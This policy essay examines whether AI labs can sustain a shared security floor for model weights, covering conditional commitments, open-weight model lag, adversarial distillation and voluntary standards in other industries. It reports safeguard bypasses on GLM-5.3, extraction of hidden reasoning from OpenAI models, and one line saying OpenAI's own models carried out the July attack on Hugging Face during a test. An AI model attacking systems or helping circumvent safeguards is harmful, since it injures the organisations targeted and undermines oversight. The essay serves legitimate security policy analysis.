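Anthropic replaced part of its old commitment with three promises about competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
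- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work until it can.
- If it has strong evidence that one competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to catch up. It won't necessarily delay anything.

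Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is close to how a lab would behave in an assurance game. The promise is fragile because it holds only if all relevant competitors are careful, so one secretive or reckless lab releases Anthropic from the duty to wait. The duty to delay when Anthropic leads covers the opposite situation, in which it loses little by being careful.

Neither duty applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a security floor would be most useful and most burdensome. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it hasn't promised to.

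Anthropic's promise to copy a rival's better protection could matter sooner, because it doesn't depend on a highly capable model. DeepMind's new measures against insiders might qualify if they improve significantly on Anthropic's. But Anthropic would first need strong evidence of what DeepMind had done, and security teams prefer to keep such details private.

### A test in November 2026

These promises came closest to being tested on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR had calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by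 mid-July. Anthropic based its November decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

One of Anthropic's promises about rivals covers models that it "will imminently develop", so an expected model could still bring those promises into play. But a duty to delay would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that it was well ahead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were careful. Leading American labs are often only a few months apart, and nobody publishes enough about their security to prove the second condition. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold without either duty to delay applying. It said it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

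Competition also makes it harder to get the evidence that such promises depend on. Anthropic removed some forecasts from what METR could publish, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a sensible reason to withhold research data, but if every lab withholds whatever might help its rivals, each will struggle to get strong evidence that the others are careful.

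OpenAI's use of its permission is easier to monitor because the company must announce any adjustment. In August 2026, it concluded under the same framework that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that conclusion to the company's own tests and expert assessments, not to anything a competitor did.

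### Commitments or exits?

If labs are in an assurance game, conditional promises could support a security floor once rivals start to act. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits this reading best, and DeepMind's call for common standards is consistent with it. OpenAI's permission also fits, since a lab in an assurance game does less when it expects others to do less.

The promises are not reciprocal, however. If OpenAI adopted much stronger protection, Anthropic might have to respond. If Anthropic adopted it, OpenAI's clause would require nothing, because it only covers careless rivals. For a floor to form, several labs would have to promise to strengthen their security when the others do.

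Even matching promises could leave every lab waiting for the others. Suppose three labs at SL3 each promise to adopt SL4 once the other two have done so. All three could stay at SL3 forever without breaking their word. A better promise would be to adopt SL4 by a fixed date if the other two sign the same promise. No lab would be bound until all three had signed, and then each would have to adopt SL4 by that date without waiting for the others to finish.

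A less charitable reading is that the clauses let companies escape their commitments. Each company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless or careful enough for its clause to apply, and it has a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI at least has to explain itself publicly and keep stronger safeguards than the rival. A company can also weaken its policy without a clause by publishing a new version, as Anthropic did with its 2025 change on insiders. Anthropic's rules require only that it approve the new version internally, release the text by the day it takes effect and record the differences.

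The less charitable reading seems more accurate for the most expensive protections. Anthropic's policy lets it go without SL4 while competitors do, and OpenAI's gives it a possible reason to relax. Neither company has promised to raise its weight security to a named level if rivals reach it. But both readings assume that a lab's security mostly follows its competitors', and Anthropic's recent spending doesn't fit that assumption well.

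### Spending without waiting

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed initial training of its next frontier model from that month to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and set up highly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

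A six-week delay matters in this industry, since it is about half of a three-month lead over a rival. In the simplest version of either game, a lab wouldn't accept that delay without some confidence that its rivals would accept one too. Anthropic announced its delay without making it conditional on what rivals did.

Self-interest may explain much of Anthropic's security spending. The company had recently filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, and the theft of its flagship model would be hard to explain to investors. Its spending may therefore not depend on what rivals do, because the protection is worth the cost to Anthropic alone. The evidence for how much protection the money bought comes from Anthropic itself, which hasn't said that the new clusters meet a particular RAND security level.

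Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers another explanation, the "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press can have a similar effect. If he is right, a lab that moves first loses less than the simple game assumes, because its reputation attracts staff and puts pressure on its rivals.

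This account is plausible for practices that outsiders can see, such as delaying a model. It is less convincing for the details of how companies protect model weights, which job candidates can't inspect. In addition to companies setting an example, Amodei wants a law requiring them to assess security risks before they train or internally deploy new frontier models, with regulators able to block models they find unacceptably dangerous.

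How other labs respond would be better evidence than the delay. If OpenAI or Google also held back a training run to strengthen its protection, that would support Amodei's account and the assurance game. If they used the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic would have less reason to delay its next model, and its policy wouldn't require a delay while the race remained close.

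## Do open-weight releases and companies outside the agreement defeat it?

Even if OpenAI and Google matched Anthropic's spending on security, other developers would keep publishing models that anyone can download. If those models are nearly as good as the protected ones, members of the agreement spend time and money meeting a security floor that keeps very little from attackers.

### Why guard what others give away?

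In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build working cyber exploits without human help. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. When Anthropic tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). By that measure, stealing Mythos Preview in April would have put a thief about four months ahead of someone who waited to download GLM-5.3 for free.

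The downloaded model also came with weak safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

Companies outside the agreement also avoid the expense and delays of meeting the floor. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't need armed guards or an isolated network to protect them. Its staff can copy the files freely, and no security team can hold up the release. If the floor slows its members down, customers can switch to models from companies outside it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

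Anthropic ran the GLM-5.3 tests itself and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's rank among open models. But being the best open model doesn't mean matching the guarded models, and other measurements show a larger gap between the two groups.

### How far behind are open models?

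Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score per model. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

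Individual scores on the index are quite uncertain. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, but Epoch's range for it is 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below GPT-5's score, and the high end is almost level with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. The four-month average is therefore more reliable than the lag for any one model, but it could still be too short if developers of open models train more heavily towards well-known tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a less familiar task, reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly.

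The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' cyber ability directly in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that usually require a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months.

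The second kind of test is closer to a real attack, because the model has to work through a simulated company network alone. One of AISI's networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack defenders who could notice an intruder, although that makes them easier for every model, open or closed.

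AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seemed to be closing. But AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also didn't tune the open models for the tests, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

In October, Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, published a newer estimate for Epoch that includes GLM-5.3.

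| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | Nearly 7 months or more |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

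Barry's estimate fits poorly with Anthropic's comparison. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, but Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April. The near-tie Anthropic reported came from one benchmark about one piece of software, so GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at that task and weaker elsewhere. A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable range for planning a floor, though nobody has a comparable estimate for biological weapons, where the lag may be different.

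### What a few months are worth

Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 January, uses it internally for two months and starts selling it on 1 March. An open-weight developer matches it on 1 July, four months after release. A thief who copies the weights in early January has them for six months before anyone can download an equally capable model, while a thief who copies them in early May has them for two. After 1 July, stealing the weights gains a thief nothing, because an equally capable model is free to download.

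Weight protection gives a lab at most about four months of exclusive access after release, plus however long it kept the model internal. If open-weight models took eight months to catch up, a thief who stole the model two months before release would have a ten-month head start. Published estimates of this lag compare release dates, so they leave out the internal period, which may be the most valuable to a spy, who could otherwise know little about the model.

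The four months also start again with each new model, so a spy service that relied on downloads would always be months behind one that could steal every model. The gap in ability can also be large. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index in June, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then, the best closed model had scored 60. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

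A floor is still worth less if an open model soon matches the stolen one. In the earlier hypothetical, protections costing $100 million a year cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5. A theft cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $3 billion, so the protections were worth $200 million. Suppose the $3 billion of harm builds up evenly over a year, but an open model with the same ability appears after four months. The theft itself then causes only $1 billion of harm to others, and the protections are worth $100 million, exactly what they cost. With an eight-month lag, they are worth $150 million.

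Harm probably doesn't build up evenly, because a new ability is most dangerous before anyone has prepared for it. If three-quarters of the $3 billion in harm occurs in the first four months, the protections are worth about $160 million even with a four-month lag. Their value depends on how much damage a thief can do early on, not just on the length of the lag.

### Distillation

A company outside the floor can buy access to a closed model, send it a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, without stealing weights or waiting for someone to publish a comparable model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one trained on them the student. Developers routinely use distillation on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes "adversarial" when someone does it without permission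 from the teacher's owner.

How much a student model learns from a teacher model's answers depends partly on how many answers the student's developer can collect and how much computing power that developer has, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The student may learn the teacher's skill at finding software flaws without learning to refuse to exploit them.

In September, three US agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got round limits on access from China by buying premium subscriptions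 in bulk, sharing them among developers and using resellers, and could switch routes automatically if a provider blocked them.

The details warrant some caution because the agencies are accusing American companies' foreign competitors. The evidence for who was behind a particular campaign can also be thin. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot AI for part of one campaign without offering hard evidence.

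That campaign began in the first week of July 2026 and targeted OpenAI's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model generates before it answers a hard question. OpenAI keeps these steps from customers, partly because they are valuable training material for a rival. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to get at the reasoning, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

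In November OpenAI reported much stronger defences. In its own test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning a model had generated for an earlier prompt. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says they succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes a second test, in which attackers' success at recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

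If real attempts succeeded at the same rates as in the first test, collecting 100,000 pieces of hidden reasoning would once have taken about 185,000 attempts and would now take 50 million, which should be much easier to notice. These are OpenAI's figures, and no outsider has reproduced them. The company used six attacker models and adapted its attacks to the defences, which makes the test harder to pass than a fixed list of attacks would be. But a determined team may find a method that none of the six tried.

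A more basic limit is that the test measures only the theft of hidden reasoning, not all distillation. OpenAI also ran a study in which two copies of the same student model learned from a teacher's work on coding and defensive security. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what a customer sees, including the answers and a summary of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at cyber tasks after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better when they had less.

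Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to help somewhat, but a rival can still learn from the answers, which a lab has to show paying customers to stay in business. The lab can close suspicious accounts, and OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of them a week and shares warning signs with other providers. Blocked users can move to a competitor, so each lab's defences work better if the others have them too. That makes distillation a reasonable subject for a common rule, alongside weight security.

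Distillation works only on models that a company lets people use, so unlike theft, it can't reach a model kept for internal research. A thief with that model's weights could query it without limit and read its hidden reasoning without risking an account ban. The current lag exists partly because would-be copiers have to work through guarded services. With the weights, an open-weight developer could probably catch up much faster, so giving up on security because the lag is short could make it shorter.

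### Who is outside the pledges?

None of the six companies in the US advisory signed either the 2023 or the 2026 White House pledge. Only one of them, Z.ai, was among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul. Several other developers that have signed pledges to protect weights also publish some of their own.

| Developer | Pledges | What it does with its weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not in either White House pledge or the original Seoul group | Publish those of their main models |
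| Alibaba | The same | Publishes some and sells access to others |
| Z.ai | Seoul | Publishes those of its GLM models, including GLM-5.3 |
| Mistral AI | Seoul and Paris | Publishes many |
| OpenAI, Google | White House 2023, Seoul and the Accord | Publish weaker models and guard the strongest |
| Meta | White House 2023, Seoul and the Accord | Long published its main models, but sells access to its 2026 model Muse Spark |

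A company can publish the weights of one model and keep those of another private. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, whose weights it kept. Epoch AI scores the open model at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0, a gap slightly larger than the average between open and closed models in 2026. Publishing gpt-oss-120b therefore gave away little that a thief would have wanted from OpenAI.

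None of these releases breaks the 2023 promise, because it covers only unreleased weights. The Seoul commitments are a little stricter, since a company may not deploy a model that exceeds its own risk limits. But Z.ai still had not published a framework in June 2026, two months before it released GLM-5.3, so outsiders had no stated limit to judge the release against.

The White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models has a similar gap. It doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

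A security floor could close the gap for its own members by having them promise not to publish the weights of any model dangerous enough to require SL3 protection. OpenAI and Google could accept this fairly easily because they already keep their strongest models closed. Mistral would find it harder, and Z.ai or DeepSeek would have no reason to accept it. Small labs often gain the most from publishing, since a free model attracts users and costs nothing to guard.

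Companies outside the agreement may gain less from the members' delays than it first appears. A six-week delay like Anthropic's is about a third of a four-month lead, so a rival working independently would gain a lot from it. But a company that depends on distilling the leaders' models has to wait for the leaders to release them. If the US agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, a delay by the leaders would hold those companies back too. An American rival that trains its own models and doesn't join the agreement is probably a greater threat to it.

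### Using the months for defence

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities are available to everyone. The clearest example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which, according to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws when defenders did.

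However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer.

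Defenders can therefore lose much of their head start between writing a fix and delivering it. Releasing fixes faster would help against both stolen and downloaded models. A software company may ship a fix in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine would normally take longer than the whole four-to-seven-month lag. A short lag therefore weakens the case for a floor more for models that could help make biological weapons than for those that could help attack software, because defenders can do less before the open version arrives.

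### The case for open models

Open weights have some benefits that a guarded model can't offer, several of which AISI lists. Organisations can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change. Researchers can also study how it works from the inside. When Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, for example, its staff could alter the model's weights and test how easily the refusals could be removed, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

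The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced on 27 July 2026, has made the most organised case for openness in security. Its founders also include Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face, IBM and Salesforce. They want defenders to have strong open tools that they can trust and control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). They argue that too much of AI security is closed, and compare AI with open-source software, which gave the industry a shared foundation that anyone could inspect.

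Their best evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face. The company first tried using leading closed models to help analyse the break-in, but safeguards meant to stop hackers also blocked the defenders. It then used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to respond. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated. He argued that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue on one point, that defenders need models that won't refuse them in an emergency, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs the same access. Labs could approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Glasswing,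 although a small company under attack may not have been approved.

The alliance's main proposal so far is SAFE, its confidential system for reporting AI incidents. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published the SAFE guidelines on 4 August as a draft for public comment. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting with Nvidia. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), recommendations to members would rest on evidence from reported incidents, not on advice from vendors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by then, so the companies with the most valuable weights would not report incidents through it.

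Microsoft and Amazon contributed tools to the alliance, but both also promised in 2023 to protect their unreleased weights. A company can sensibly publish one model and protect the weights of another, so a floor that applies to models based on their capabilities would leave most of the alliance's work untouched.

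## When have voluntary standards held in other industries?

American chemical companies, nuclear plant operators, card companies, electric utilities and stockbrokers have all tried something similar to the self-enforced common standard that AI labs are considering. The results vary a good deal, and the standards that clearly changed what companies did relied on more than promises.

| Scheme | Who wrote the standard | Who checks it | What a breach costs | What happened |
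|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: Responsible Care, 1989 | The industry's trade association | At first each member; since 2005, outside auditors | Mild pressure, with expulsion as a distant threat | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies; evidence on accidents is mixed |
| Nuclear power: INPO, 1979 | INPO and the plant operators | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, trouble with the regulator | Plants became much more reliable |
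| Payment cards: PCI DSS | A council set up by the card industry | Assessors and automated scans | Penalties under contract, or losing the right to take cards | Shops and banks adopted it widely, but some passed with serious weaknesses |
| Electricity: NERC | The utilities, through NERC | NERC, now with a federal regulator | Very little before 2005; fines since | Some utilities ignored the voluntary rules, so Congress made them binding |
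| Stockbroking: FINRA | FINRA, with a federal regulator's approval | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the industry | The system has lasted for decades but can miss well-hidden fraud |

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched its Responsible Care code in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash compared several such codes and found that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

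Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 practices. The codes set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

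Some scholars thought such a scheme could work because companies would shame laggards, absorb new values and teach one another cheaper ways to cut waste. Others expected polluters to join to improve their reputations and then do very little. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, tested both predictions with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996.

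King and Lenox used a federal register where plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of a substance that companies must report when they spill one pound or more counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size making a given product, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate.

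Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After 1990, non-members cleaned up faster than before, while members improved no faster than they had in the late 1980s. In the simplest comparison, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster. One possible flaw is that members may have reported their pollution more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were compared with non-members.

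King and Lenox suggest that the code worked partly as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders might have learned something from the differences. Instead, good and bad companies could point to the same logo. A vague security floor for model weights could similarly let a careless lab cite its membership when asked how it protects them.

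Responsible Care did better on accidents, at least in one study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and accounted for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method put the number prevented at only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. That may be why a weak code helped with accidents and not pollution. As with pollution, much of the damage from a stolen model falls outside the company that lost it.

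In 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports the same for emissions at 821 plants. Certification may still have had some effect, since serious accidents are rare and a modest effect would be hard to detect. But an auditor can only check what a code requires. If the code requires a waste reduction plan, the auditor can confirm that the plan exists, even if it saves little waste.

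The Responsible Care programme is still running. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that more than 150 companies took part in 2023, and that injuries and certain emissions fell. Those falls are little evidence of the programme's effect without a comparison with non-members, and members compared poorly with non-members in the 1990s.

### Nuclear power: one accident could ruin everyone

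In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company directly responsible for operating a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

The operators had realised that the public and the government would blame the whole industry for the next accident. A second meltdown anywhere could have closed plants everywhere, including the best-run ones, so the operators had good reason to let one another inspect their plants. Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* from this shared risk. He conducted more than 100 interviews and described an appalling state of safety before the accident, followed by a transformation in which INPO was a powerful force.

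The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes its standards with the operators and often goes beyond what the law requires. It inspects plants to check that they meet the standards, and by the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Staff from other companies join the inspection teams, so the inspectors know how a plant works and take ideas back to their own. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) put its annual budget at $81.6 million and its workforce at about 360, many of them on loan from members, who also lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.

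The board consists of executives from the companies that INPO inspects, much like the operating board of the Frontier Model Forum. INPO could still put pressure on members because they had given it the means to do so:

- It grades each plant and, in a closed session once a year, shows the chief executives a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.
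- It can take a complaint to a company's chief executive and then to its board of directors.
- It shares its reports with the industry's collective insurer, and a plant's grade affects what the company pays for insurance.
- It can suspend a company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. By 2007 it had never needed to.

In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Operators knew that if they ignored INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence, might step in. INPO normally keeps its findings about a plant confidential, but King and Lenox report that it twice passed an assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

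In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its safety systems shut the reactor down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures, and there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout. Operators had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice, because a plant that runs without interruption sells more electricity.

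Members of the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill considered INPO a model for the oil industry. The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, called the nuclear industry's self-regulation a "great success" but said it complemented government regulation rather than replacing it.

### Payment cards: rules with a contract behind them

Anyone who stores card numbers carelessly also puts banks and cardholders at risk. After widespread fraud, the card industry wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 requirements covering matters such as network access and regular testing. A company that can't follow a requirement as written may use another method if it shows that the method is as secure. Mitch and colleagues think such detailed rules suit the industry because shops, payment processors and banks handle similar data in similar ways.

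No American federal law created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and a shop could in theory ignore it, but in practice it has little choice. Shops take cards under contracts with banks, which must follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. A shop that breaks the rules may face charges passed on by its bank or lose the ability to accept cards, which few retailers could survive.

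The card networks' security standard is the best evidence among the five cases that a private security floor can hold without a regulator. However, the networks mainly impose it on other companies. They benefit when a shop improves its security, and the shop bears most of the cost, so they have little reason to be lenient. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a security floor for model weights, they would bear the cost themselves.

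Passing a check also doesn't guarantee security. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some of the scanners used to check compliance did not consistently detect known flaws. As a result, companies with significant unfixed weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

### Electricity: voluntary until the lights went out

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led utilities to create the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversaw voluntary standards for decades.

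Utilities had strong reasons to cooperate. They share electricity when demand is high, so one company's neglect can cut off its neighbours' supply, and a blackout is impossible to hide. Some utilities still failed to follow the standards fully, and NERC had no legal power to make them, so it asked Congress for that power. In August 2003 the largest blackout in the grid's history cut off about 50 million people, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 let NERC penalise companies that broke the rules.

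The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator approves and can enforce them. Even so, they could be stricter. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 government review that found NERC's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended.

The case is discouraging for voluntary floors because utilities had better conditions for compliance than AI developers do. They could see one another's failures and suffered from them directly, yet some kept falling short for years. The voluntary period was still useful, because when Congress acted, it could give legal authority to an organisation that already had standards and people who understood them.

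### Stockbroking: a private body with the law behind it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for the AI companies' planned body SAFA, is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates. American law requires nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally can't stay in that business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of FINRA's rules and can review its punishments.

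Brokers have therefore accepted rules that many would probably refuse if they could leave. But FINRA's examiners can miss violations, and its oversight covers only part of what a firm may do. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm was a member, yet neither FINRA nor the SEC exposed the fraud he ran from it before the fraud collapsed in December 2008. His victims received convincing account statements, so they had no reason to complain. A lab might likewise have no reason to suspect that its weights had been copied.

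### What RAND drew from American security rules

The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues is mostly evidence about rules backed by a law or a government contract, with PCI DSS as the main exception. Its nuclear case is the NRC, the federal regulator, rather than INPO, the industry's own body. Its chemical case is a set of federal anti-terrorism rules rather than the industry's Responsible Care program. Mitch and colleagues count seven compliance regimes, but one of their tables also lists FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies and which their fuller comparison leaves out.

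Mitch and colleagues identified four elements that every regime had to some degree. Where one was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security:

- **Leadership and capacity.** Someone needs the authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. The office that enforces HIPAA, the US law protecting health records, lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while reports of breaches rose sharply. At one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.
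- **Clear requirements.** Detailed rules are easier to check but can turn into box-ticking. Flexible ones suit different sites but give companies more room to do too little. Requirements also age, and the government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
- **Verification.** Someone other than the company needs to check. The US Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some hadn't even required staff to log in with more than a password, and the department later introduced outside assessments for many of them.
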